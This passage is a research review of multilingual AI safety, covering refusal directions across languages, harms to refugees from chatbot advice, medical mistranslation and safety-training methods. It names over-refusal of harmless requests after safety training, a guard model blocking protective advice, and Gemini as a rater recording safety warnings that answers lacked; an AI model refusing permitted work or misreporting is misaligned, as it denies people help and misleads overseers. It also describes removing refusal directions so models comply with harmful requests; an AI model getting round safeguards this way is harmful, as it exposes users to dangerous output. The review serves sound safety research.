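Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict these results in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They worked with 14 languages and did change the models' internal states. When they removed the English refusal direction, models that had refused harmful requests in German, Arabic or Korean began to comply. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, with compliance at or above about 90% in most cases. Adding a direction brought refusals back.

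Both findings can hold because they concern different things. Wang and colleagues showed that refusal depends on much the same direction whatever the language of the prompt. The retained component measures how far a harmful prompt in a particular language moves the model along that direction. Removing the direction can stop refusal in every language, but this doesn't show that harmful prompts in every language move the model far enough along it to trigger refusal.

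Wang and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to languages with extremely little data. Most of the 14 languages they tested have plenty of text, with Yoruba the clear exception. In Yoruba, the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests. Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B cut the failure rate to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

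They attributed failures outside English to harmful and harmless prompts forming less distinct clusters in those languages. The results only partly support this. In Llama, the clusters were more distinct in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22, where 1 is perfect separation), yet the model refused all but 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with three more languages, including Tajik, a close relative of Dari written in the Cyrillic alphabet. The model failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English direction reduced these rates to 1%, 41% and 43%. The model could therefore refuse some harmful requests in Tajik that it didn't refuse without the added direction. These rates cover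 only harmful requests, so they don't show how many harmless ones the model would also have refused.

Removing the English direction made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests in all four languages, but removing directions calculated from Tajik and Bashkir had weaker and less consistent effects. Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, but did not change it in Tajik. Removing the Bashkir direction raised the share to 44% in Belarusian, barely changed it in English and lowered it from 88% to 72% in Bashkir. Ivanova found a signal resembling the English one in both Tajik and Bashkir, but in other parts of the network. It was strongest at about layers 20 to 25 in Tajik and 35 to 40 in Bashkir, whereas the English direction came from layer 30. A measurement at a single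 layer, like the LoDNA percentages above, could miss such a signal. Ivanova tested only one model and checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native speakers of Belarusian, Tajik or Bashkir.

### Harm that registers too weakly

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) provide the best evidence on whether models recognise harm without acting on it. They tested three models in 23 languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Persian. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests, then of harmless requests, that each model refused.

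| Model | Amharic | Burmese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 5 | 30 / 8 | 23 / 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73 / 14 | 55 / 4 | 86 / 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 / 7 | 40 / 8 | 39 / 1 |

Refusal rates for Burmese are available, but from a paper about models' internal states rather than a safety benchmark. All three models are small and date from 2024. The judge model recorded only whether each answer was a refusal, so the other answers could have given harmful help or been unclear.

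Qwen rarely refused requests in Amharic, and it refused harmful ones about as often as harmless ones. The retained component in the LoDNA results is also only loosely related to Qwen's refusal rates. For literal prompts, the component was about −1% in both Swahili and Amharic, but Qwen refused five times as many harmful requests in Swahili.

Aziz and colleagues then calculated one direction from the ten high-resource languages together and scored each prompt by its position along it. They used the AUC to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest were far above chance.

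However, the harmful prompts scored lower overall in the low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score passes 10. In English, harmful prompts score around 14 and harmless ones around 4. In another language, they score around 8 and 2. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but the model refuses almost nothing. Consistent with this, Aziz and colleagues had to add more of the direction in low-resource languages before refusals peaked.

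These results are hard to reconcile with the negative value for Amharic in LoDNA. If harmful Amharic prompts moved Llama's activations backwards along a shared direction, they would not usually score higher than harmless ones. The two teams measured Llama at different layers (10 and 16). Aziz and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because they translated the same harmless prompts into every language.

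The harmful prompts in their test came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the scores may partly reflect differences in subject and phrasing. A model might detect that a prompt mentions weapons without identifying what the user wants to do with them. This would also explain why small models can separate harmful from harmless prompts so well but fail most comprehension tests.

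A model may detect harm in a prompt and still not refuse. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a model tested in English and several Indian languages. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's language from the model's internal state 99.6% of the time at the first layer but only 40% of the time at layer 11, so the middle of the network removes much of what is specific to a language. The model detects harm there in every language tested, though more strongly in English. The change that produces a refusal comes later and points in a direction almost unrelated to the harm signal. If detecting harm and producing a refusal are separate steps, the link between them can be strong in one language and weak in another.

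This also makes the term "refusal direction" slightly misleading. Subtracting harmless from harmful prompts gives a direction for harm, which may not be the one that produces refusals. Aziz and colleagues make almost the same calculation and call the result a harmfulness direction.

Refusal fails for different reasons in different models. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmful prompts from the model's internal state, and added the refusal direction whenever it detected one. The models still did not refuse some harmful prompts. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of these. In Qwen, it had flagged 68% of them, but the model did not refuse even with the direction added. A better detection threshold would therefore fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but leave most of Qwen's.

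### Resource level and script

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares 18 languages, grouped into four tiers by how much text models have to learn from. The languages include Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba but not Amharic or Burmese. For each harmful prompt, the researchers created a harmless one with the same structure and length, which largely keeps differences in phrasing from affecting the comparison.

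Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of translated harmful prompts in the top tier of languages and over 70% in the two lowest. In the three upper tiers, a simple classifier could identify harmful prompts from the model's internal state with an AUC of at least 0.85. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers. Refusal therefore seems to fail in languages with a moderate amount of text because the harm signal is too weak to trigger it, and in languages with very little text because the signal itself breaks down.

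Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal even in Yoruba. Their prompts were easier to tell apart, so the stricter result probably applies better to languages with as little text as Tigrinya.

The amount of text is still an imperfect predictor. Refusal was much less reliable in Swahili than in the other languages in its tier, and Qwen 2.5 7B failed to refuse 96% of the harmful Swahili prompts. When the researchers presented prompts in a script other than the language's usual one, refusals became much rarer in some languages and more common in others. These changes were more closely related to the language's usual script than to the amount of text. Hausa and Rohingya are each written in more than one script, so a developer who tests a model in only one script could misjudge how it responds to another.

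The failure rates probably overstate how often the models gave harmful help. Ifebi and colleagues filtered the answers by language, length and encoding, but didn't check whether they made sense. They then counted every remaining answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. Two of their three models gave mostly unclear output in Somali.

### Reward models and the 50% figure

Safety training may also fail because the program that grades answers cannot judge them in the language. This program is a reward model. It takes a request and an answer and returns a score, and developers then train the chat model to produce answers that score highly. To build a reward model, they take preference data and adjust the model to make this loss as small as possible:

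loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of other answer)

As before, σ turns a number into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two points higher and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so training pushes the scores towards the human ranking. A reward model's accuracy is the share of new pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. At 50% it does no better than chance, and the chat model learns nothing useful from it.

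Citing Shen and colleagues, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that reward models reach only 49 to 50% in low-resource languages. They argue that safety training added after a model's first training therefore cannot work in those languages. They add that other researchers should replicate the figure.

The original experiment was small. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model, built on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, with English preference data that they had machine-translated. Its accuracy averaged 49.4% in the low-resource languages and 63.3% in the high-resource ones. An additional training technique raised these figures to 49.9% and 65.9%. The low-resource languages in these training experiments were Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Kamba (spoken in Kenya) and Halh Mongolian. Poor translation may have blurred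 the difference between good and bad answers, which would make any reward model look worse. Lucas and colleagues write that the result holds regardless of model size, but an experiment with one 7-billion-parameter model cannot show that.

The table shows how safety training affected the results in the rest of the experiment, measured as the percentage of relevant answers that were harmful.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
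|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| Trained on translated examples of good answers | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| The same, then trained with the reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

Before safety training, there was hardly any gap between high- and low-resource languages. The gap opened because the training worked better in high-resource languages, which supports the idea that the training signal is weaker in low-resource ones. But training with the reward model raised the harmful rate in both groups, by 8.6 and 7.4 points, so this particular reward model was not much use even in high-resource languages such as Spanish and French.

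Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the scarcity of text in low-resource languages in the first stage of training. To test this, they repeated the training on translated examples with a version of Llama 2 that had first been trained on additional multilingual text. The rate of harmful responses fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. Scarcity of text remains a plausible cause, but this test offers little support for it.

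### Harm in local terms

The paired prompts in LoDNA compare literal translation with local wording. Localised prompts had a lower retained component than literal ones in 10 of the 12 model-language combinations, but never by more than 3.2 percentage points. In Qwen, localised Amharic prompts moved the model slightly further along the English direction than literal ones did, and at other layers the difference sometimes changed sign. Most of the English signal was already missing with literal translations, so local wording cannot be the main reason it is missing.

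This was a mild test of local language, though. In one Swahili pair, the two versions differ by a single word, a more colloquial term for "fake". An insult that only one region understands is much more local than that, as is a comment that is threatening only to readers who know what happened to other people like the victim. A model could refuse every literal request in Amharic and still miss both. To test for this, researchers would need prompts written originally in the local language by people who know how threats sound there.

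## What harm reaches refugees, aid workers and other ordinary users?

Most people who write to a chatbot in Pashto or Tigrinya presumably want help with a form, a rash or a job application. Testing a chatbot with harmful requests is a poor way to measure how well it serves them. A wrong answer can hurt them, as can advice that would be sound almost anywhere else.

### Who is asking

There seem to be no public figures on how many people use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in Somali, Hausa or Burmese. Possible users include many of the world's forcibly displaced people, relatives abroad and people who never left home. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid organisation, cites a global figure of nearly 118 million displaced people.

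The best evidence on how people use the models comes from *Building LLMs?* (Popken and Raman, 2026), which interviewed 56 experts and professionals in law, education and journalism in 24 countries. Those in poorer countries tended to use the models for more ambitious tasks, and where services were scarce, people had begun to use them in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists. A mistake matters more when nobody qualified will check it. Interviewees in Africa, Asia, South America and the Middle East were still more positive about the technology than those in Europe and North America, probably because many had no lawyer or teacher to compare it with.

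Aid organisations also run their own assistants. The IRC's Signpost programme has given displaced people information online since 2015. In late 2024 it was testing chatbots in 11 languages across El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024). A Signpost planning document for early 2025 shows that staff had not yet decided whether AI should answer clients directly or only draft replies for human moderators.

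The pilots have since grown. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, the IRC's entry in a list of prize-winning projects, reports that they have served 9,202 people, reached 11 countries and added eight languages, including Dari, Pashto, Hausa and Creole. *Signpost*, an IRC fundraising page, reports that the whole programme has 18 million active users, about 2,000 times as many as the AI pilots served. The pilots' figures cover reach and uptime, but not the quality of answers in each language.

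The Signpost assistant retrieves relevant information and has a model write an answer from it. This makes invented facts less likely, but the model still has to interpret the question correctly and write good Pashto. Shehu, a chatbot for north-east Nigeria from the organisation now called CLEAR Global, used an older design that avoids generated text. It answered Covid-19 questions in Hausa and Kanuri by choosing among replies that people had written.

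Fixed replies also have limits. Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) published more than 120 questions and answers for asylum seekers in Turkey, in languages including Pashto and Somali, and found that users wanted information tailored to their own situation. A general chatbot offers that. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, the Mozilla.ai test of guard models, reports that some people also find a general chatbot more private and ask it things they hesitate to ask an aid organisation's assistant.

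### Advice that is only dangerous for some people

Telling someone who has lost a passport to contact their embassy is good advice for a tourist but can be disastrous for a political refugee. The embassy represents the government the refugee fled, and its staff may learn from a call or visit where the refugee is living. Officials can then put pressure on relatives at home. The contact may also weaken the refugee's legal position, because under the 1951 Refugee Convention refugees can lose their status if they voluntarily accept their own country's protection again.

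Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* describes a chatbot that, in a Farsi answer about a political refugee, recommended contacting the Iranian embassy. To catch such an answer, a guard model would need information that the user was seeking asylum, from which country and on what grounds, and users often leave some of this out.

Another answer advised a user to contact local authorities about enrolling an undocumented child in school. Respond Crisis Translation, a group of translators and interpreters who work with refugees, writes that this would result in detention and deportation. That overstates the risk, which depends on the country and on which office the parent calls. Public schools in the United States, for example, must admit children whatever their immigration status.

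A wrong answer about a legal deadline can be just as harmful. One question in the Mozilla.ai test came from an imagined Iranian in Milan who asked how long they had to appeal against a rejected asylum claim. The three chatbots gave numbers around 15 and 30 days, and their Farsi and English answers were inconsistent. Italy has used both periods for different procedures, so an answer can match a real deadline and still be wrong for this person. Someone who has 15 days but trusts an answer of 30 may lose the right to appeal. A guard model approved such answers as factual, although it could not look up the law.

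A chatbot's tone can also create local danger. Protection officers at Signpost noticed that its chatbots were ordering users to take action in an authoritative voice. Signpost then added a fourth measure, "Managing Expectations", to the three it already used to judge answers. A person in a camp may reasonably assume that an order from an aid organisation's chatbot comes from the organisation itself, and follow it despite their own better knowledge of the place.

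### Pakzad's evaluation in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish

Roya Pakzad's organisation Taraaz and Respond Crisis Translation ran a larger human evaluation of such answers in 2025. Its data are public as Taraaz's *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025). Experts wrote 120 prompts about matters such as healthcare, asylum procedures, school enrolment, money and digital surveillance. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered in English and in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto or Sorani, the Kurdish of Iraq and western Iran. Eight linguists then made 655 evaluations, scoring the answers in each language on six dimensions:

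- actionability, or whether the user could follow the advice in practice
- factual accuracy
- tone and empathy
- non-discrimination
- safety and privacy
- refusals and access to information

Every model's answers in the other languages were less accurately worded, less specific to the user's situation, less practical and less empathetic than its English answers. The differences in accuracy and tone were largest in Sorani and Pashto. Rebaz, a Sorani linguist, reported that some of the Kurdish text was complete nonsense.

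The evaluation shows a pattern more reliably than it measures the pattern's size. Its 655 evaluations were split among four languages and three models, which leaves about 55 for each combination. Eight linguists covered the four languages, so one strict person could noticeably shift a language's scores. Native speakers may also notice a cold or clumsy tone more readily in their own language than in English, which would exaggerate the gap in empathy, though not the nonsense in Sorani. Taraaz warns that the evaluators did not always fully check names, laws and contact details, so some of the data on factual accuracy are unreliable.

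Gemini 2.5 Flash also rated the answers, including its own. The linguists flagged differences in tone and empathy in 241 cases, and Gemini flagged them in 159. Gemini never chose "unsure", while the linguists often did when rating fairness. In several cases, Gemini recorded a safety warning that the answer did not contain. An aid organisation that relied on Gemini's ratings would overestimate the safety of its assistant.

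Pakzad alone scored the chatbots' English and Farsi answers for the Mozilla.ai test, separately from the 655 evaluations. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini averaged 4.53 in English and 4.31 in Farsi, and GPT-4o averaged 3.93 and 3.66. Mistral Small averaged 4.10 in English, so Gemini's Farsi answers scored higher than either competitor's English answers. For a Farsi speaker, the choice of chatbot mattered more than the language of the question. The same may not hold in Pashto or Sorani, which have much less text for the models to learn from.

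The size of these gaps is uncertain. The researchers also published Pakzad's scores on a scale from 0 to 4, for comparison with another guard. On that scale, Mistral's gap between English and Farsi was 0.94 points instead of 0.55, and GPT-4o's was 0.13 instead of 0.27, with English scoring better in every case.

### Medical instructions in Amharic and Tigrinya

Some of the most alarming evidence concerns translation programs, which health workers use when no interpreter is available. In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into both Amharic and Tigrinya. Half the sentences came from health information published by the World Health Organization and half from a Boston hospital's discharge instructions. Native speakers rated each translation for accuracy and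 clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

| English | Meaning of the translation | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Insecticide | Tigrinya |
| Smallpox | Syphilis | Tigrinya |
| Gonorrhoea | Diabetes | Tigrinya |
| Fever | Coughing | Tigrinya |
| Seizure | Erosion | Amharic |
| Incision | Ankle | Amharic |
| Apply gauze dressing | Wear gasoline cloth | Amharic |

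A patient might recognize the mention of gasoline as a mistake and ask again, but omissions are harder to notice. One Amharic translation left out the word "amoxicillin" but kept the dose, and another dropped the "non" from an instruction to put no weight on a limb. Medical terms caused most of the errors that the team rated as high-risk or life-threatening. Rewording the English first, or translating through a related language, removed some errors but introduced others.

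In the hospital instructions, more than 17% of the mistranslations carried a high clinical risk. The researchers chose sentences that would show a wide range of errors, so a clinic should not expect the same rate.

The insecticide example has since become a standard illustration of neglected AI harms. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article on the news site Rest of World, uses it in a passage that *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes* quotes. But Nigatu and colleagues tested a translation program on text written in English. A chatbot that answers a Tigrinya question directly might make fewer such errors, or different ones. They also recorded dangerous sentences but did not count how many patients acted on them.

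Chandran's article also quotes Elizabeth Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa, who argues that big companies concentrate on risks such as deception, cyberattacks and bioweapons and pay little attention to language failures or discrimination. In her own article, *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) disputes the hope that common testing standards will extend safety from one country to another, because it assumes that countries already agree on what safety is. Her point applies to the embassy case, since a company can test thoroughly for every risk on its list without checking whether a referral is safe for a refugee.

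### Errors in an asylum file

An asylum claim often depends on whether a person's story is consistent across many documents, so a mistranslated date or place can look like a lie. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* reports that translation errors in Pashto and Dari led to the rejection of at least one Afghan's claim within a year. One of the organisation's translators estimated that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if they relied on machine translation. That figure is an opinion, and the organisation has an interest in the demand for human translators. Its case work is better evidence, since its staff help people appeal against refusals caused by such errors.

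Aid workers get better results on some simpler tasks. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) compared how well commercial and open-weight models recognise reports of human rights violations in seven languages. The models with safety and instruction training kept nearly the same accuracy in languages such as Lingala and Burmese, while the open-weight models were much more sensitive to the language of the prompt. A human rights group could therefore reasonably use a strong commercial model to sort reports from Myanmar. The result does not carry over to chatbots that give advice, because advising a report's author in Burmese is much harder than sorting the report.

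### Help withheld and distress missed

In one case, the linguists in Pakzad's evaluation found that the English answers were sometimes more cautious. An undocumented user described chest pain, night sweats and weight loss, which can be signs of tuberculosis, and said they could not see a doctor. In every evaluation outside English, the chatbots listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes declined to give the list, warned that the symptoms were serious and urged the user to get medical care. It never did so in Pashto, Arabic or Sorani.

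A refusal was the safer answer, but not a very good one for someone who had just ruled out seeing a doctor. A useful reply would have explained that herbs do not cure tuberculosis and helped the user find a clinic that treats people without papers.

Safeguards can also block advice that protects people. In one scenario from the Mozilla.ai test, officials in Croatia tell an asylum seeker to unlock their phone and social media accounts, and the asylum seeker asks whether they can object. A guard model marked a Farsi answer as a violation because the answer discussed separate phones and new accounts, which the guard classified as ways of evading the law. If an operator had blocked the answer because of that verdict, the user would also have lost its suggestion to consult a lawyer. Small models can also withhold help by refusing to answer, as Aya did with a third of harmless questions in Somali.

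There is very little evidence on missed signs of self-harm. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues tested models on eight mental-health datasets in various languages and wrote that performance outside English had not been thoroughly explored. In a trial for the IRC, models identified messages that showed urgent risks, including thoughts of self-harm, with about 99% accuracy, but the messages were synthetic and only in English, Arabic and French. When such messages are rare, a filter can also miss many of them and still have high accuracy.

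People in distress often use local expressions. Haitians may speak of *reflechi twòp*, "thinking too much", which can describe ordinary worry or serious depression. A model that takes the phrase literally could offer relaxation tips when it should ask whether the person is safe.

### Whose knowledge the answers rest on

When chatbots cite web sources, readers can see whose account of a crisis they use. In allAfrica's *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (2026), Hezron Ochiel examined 1,083 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave when answering questions about humanitarian crises in ten African countries. Only 5.5% of the citations led to organisations based in the country concerned, while 68.8% led to United Nations agencies or other multilateral bodies. UNICEF was cited most often, and the top ten organisations accounted for 58.8% of all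 citations.

Kenya inflates the average because it supplied 31 of the 60 local citations. If about a tenth of all the citations concerned Kenya, the local share in the other nine countries was only about 3% (29 of 975). Ochiel found one local citation for Somalia, none for Sudan and none among 100 citations on the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Whitehead (2026) reports in *When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* that 28 of the 33 AI answers that cited a local organisation also cited a UN body.

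UN reports are often the best source for the number of displaced people or the spread of cholera, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a road was open this morning or which clinic has closed. A local radio station or women's group may be the only source for that. Ochiel did not measure whether more local citations would have made the answers more accurate, or how many suitable local sources existed for each question. He also asked everything in English, which probably favoured international organisations. Answers to questions in Somali or Sudanese Arabic could cite local sources more or less often.

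### Propaganda and incitement

Ordinary users can also be harmed by what other people write with a model. The tests in Hausa and Amharic show that models sometimes produce harmful text in these languages, but not that any party to a war has used one to write incitement. Real cases of AI propaganda around these conflicts differ somewhat from that feared use.

In Sudan, an anonymous TikTok account posted recordings in 2023 that seemed to come from Omar al-Bashir, the former president, whom nobody had seen in public for a year. The BBC found that somebody had probably used voice-cloning software to make a Sudanese commentator's broadcasts sound like him. The recordings reached a large audience, but safety training in a language model would not have prevented the deception, because a person had supplied the words.

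In 2024, researchers at Clemson University in the United States described a network of several hundred accounts on X that promoted Rwanda's government and crowded out discussion of its role in the war in eastern Congo. The operators had used ChatGPT to write posts. But they worked mostly in English, so weak safeguards in an African language do not explain their success, and safety training would not normally block praise for a president.

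Comparable evidence for Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya or Hausa would be hard to collect. A post in Amharic doesn't show which program generated it. A developer can look for misuse only on its own service, and only in languages that its classifiers cover or its staff can read. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

Sceptics can fairly reply that this kind of propaganda does not need a language model. Myanmar's military spread hatred of the Rohingya years before ChatGPT, and the Facebook users who hounded Meareg Amare did not need help writing in Amharic. A country at war has plenty of fluent and angry writers, but propagandists usually lack an audience, which a chatbot cannot give them.

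The reply is convincing for an army or party that recruits among native speakers, but weaker for a foreign government that wants to inflame a conflict and employs few people who know the language. A model would also let a small group produce hundreds of differently worded versions of one rumour, which platforms cannot remove simply by matching copies. For now, both uses are more plausible in Hausa than in Tigrinya, where confused text would often give the author away.

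## What has been shown to improve protection, and at what cost?

Researchers have reduced how often small open models respond unsafely in dozens of languages by training them on translated requests and good refusals. This training usually makes the models refuse more harmless requests, and sometimes makes their mathematics worse or their language clumsier. There is little evidence from conflict zones. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and judged the available methods poorly validated in African languages.

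### The 78 to 89% figure

Lucas and colleagues want developers to teach models about harm during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They report that applying a technique called safety context distillation at this stage reduced harm by 78 to 89%.

The technique comes from *Aya Model* (2024), a study of an open model for 101 languages, and its researchers used it during fine-tuning, not pretraining. It had four steps:

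1. They translated harmful requests from two public test sets, which gave 1,360 training requests per language.
2. They put an instruction in front of each request, telling the model to check for harm and explain any refusal.
3. An early version of Aya answered these requests, mostly with refusals.
4. They removed the instruction and trained the final model on the bare requests and the refusals, which made up 3% of its training mix.

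The final model therefore learned to refuse without the instruction. The researchers tested it on 120 new requests in each of 11 languages, including Arabic, Ukrainian, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic but not Amharic, Burmese, Hausa or Somali. Human reviewers read the answers in English, Arabic and Hindi, and in those languages the share of unsafe answers fell from about 90% to between 4% and 11%.

The fall was large partly because the original Aya had no safety training. A commercial model that already refuses most harmful requests has much less room to improve. After safety training, Aya scored 0.2 to 3.2 points lower on general tests, and reviewers found its refusals apologetic and repetitive. The researchers checked for needless refusals only in English and Turkish, and found one.

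Adding safety material during pretraining may still work, but this study provides no evidence that it does. Extra multilingual text before safety training did little to improve protection in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

### Training on translated examples

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way to build training data in many languages even though models often refuse to translate harmful requests. The researchers replaced the dangerous words in each English request with labelled blanks, translated the harmless remainder, and filled the blanks in the new language. They also filled the blanks with innocent words to make a matching harmless request. From 2,500 English requests, they made more than a million prompts in 44 languages.

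They then trained several models, first to imitate good answers and then to favour the better of two answers (preference training). The table shows averages over up to 60 languages, except for the mathematics score, which comes from a standard test.

| Model | Stage | Unsafe rate | Over-refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 15.9% | 4.5% | 84.0 |
| | After imitation | 1.7% | 14.1% | 67.9 |
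| | After preference training | 2.0% | 5.3% | 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Before | 21.5% | 2.7% | 83.0 |
| | After imitation | 4.3% | 28.4% | 75.6 |
| | After preference training | 2.9% | 19.8% | 76.2 |
| Apertus 8B | Before | 10.3% | 10.3% | 63.3 |
| | After imitation | 3.0% | 13.4% | 50.3 |
| | After preference training | 1.4% | 6.3% | 51.4 |

Preference training removed nearly all of the increase in over-refusal in Llama but only about a third of it in Olmo. Mathematics performance hardly recovered in any of the three models, and the researchers suspect that the general-purpose data they mixed in is the cause. Languages left out of the training improved almost as much as those included, which is encouraging for languages that nobody will translate into.

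The over-refusal figures are probably too high. When fluent speakers with safety expertise checked a sample of the prompts in 11 languages, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some refusals counted as mistakes may have been reasonable.

It is still unclear how many languages a developer needs to include in training. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compared training on 12 languages, on six high-resource ones, on English alone and on everything except English. But the English set had 2,889 examples and the 12-language set had 34,668, so a difference in their results could come from the number of languages or the amount of data.

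### What happened in Hausa

In their Hausa study, Lemofouet and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on translated safety examples. Human editors corrected 3,000 of these, partly to restore harmful meaning that the translation software had softened. Another 7,000 were unedited machine translations. A judge model gave all the scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of answers to harmful requests |
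|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Imitation, 3,000 examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Imitation, 10,000 examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Imitation and preference, 3,000 | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Imitation and preference, 10,000 | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

The refusal rate was 100% in all five cases, so it can't be used to compare them. The model learned to refuse in readable Hausa through imitation, but when trained on the smaller set it refused four in ten harmless requests.

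Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that preference training taught the model when to refuse but made it less fluent. In their table, however, the model scored almost the same on every measure after preference training as it had with no training, so this second stage may instead have undone the effects of the first.

The extra 7,000 examples helped with imitation. But the team never compared equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected examples, so the study does not show whether the editing was worth the money. The team also left out privacy violations because it considered them less relevant to Hausa speakers. That is risky for a language spoken in a conflict zone, as shown by the Facebook posts that revealed Meareg Amare's location.

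Other researchers try to limit side effects by changing less of the model. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes adjusting only the components most responsible for harmful answers in each language, about 3% of the model. This improved safety in ten languages, including Swahili and Bengali, without hurting general ability. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) targets the parts of a network that carry safety behaviour from one language to another, and reports that the model refused harmless requests about as often as the original did. Aziz and colleagues, who add a refusal direction when a classifier detects harm, warn that their method does not replace multilingual safety training.

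### How MULBERE works

Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *MULBERE*, trained Llama 2 7B to refuse even when its internal states have been pushed towards compliance. Ordinary safety training can teach a model to recognise particular wordings. Disturbing the internal states is meant to prepare it for requests it has never seen. For each language, the team did the following:

1. They took harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and translated them from English by machine.
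2. A program searched for small changes to the model's states, at four of its layers, that made the harmful answer more likely.
3. With those changes in place, they adjusted the model's weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.
4. They trained the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its general ability.

They repeated this in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, and used Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese only for testing. The table gives the unsafe rate for the version that used English conversations in the last step.

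| Language | Before | Trained in English only | MULBERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Spanish | 4.5% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Mandarin | 5.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Korean | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Arabic | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Greek | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Vietnamese | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Swahili | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Amharic | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average | 4.1% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

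The average for this version fell by 75% across all nine languages. People usually quote this figure, and the paper reports it for both versions of MULBERE and for the six training languages. But in the paper's results, the fall is 67% for this version across the six training languages, and 53% for the version with translated conversations across all nine.

Almost none of the improvement came from Amharic or Swahili, where the unsafe rate was already at or below 0.5%, and in Amharic, training in English alone did just as well. Those low rates don't show that protection was good, because Llama 2 probably could not write enough Amharic to help anyone, the program that translated the test requests often produced nonsense in such languages, and the judge model was inaccurate in both.

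Dunca and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Arabic and Swahili, and the scores barely changed. They did not measure over-refusal, and a model can answer such questions correctly and still refuse harmless requests.

### Guards and translation at the point of use

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still put a better filter in front of it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model trained in 46 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Burmese. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples. As a result, the guard learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger and flagged a Chinese sentence about nice weather. The developers fixed this by translating harmless examples as well.

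The developers used a second model to check that each harmful request was still harmful after translation. In an Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that the developers' other checks, including manual review, had found accurate. They turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so some of the languages most prone to bad translation got the fewest checks. The guard's average F1 of 91 to 92 on seven benchmarks does not show how well it works in any of these languages.

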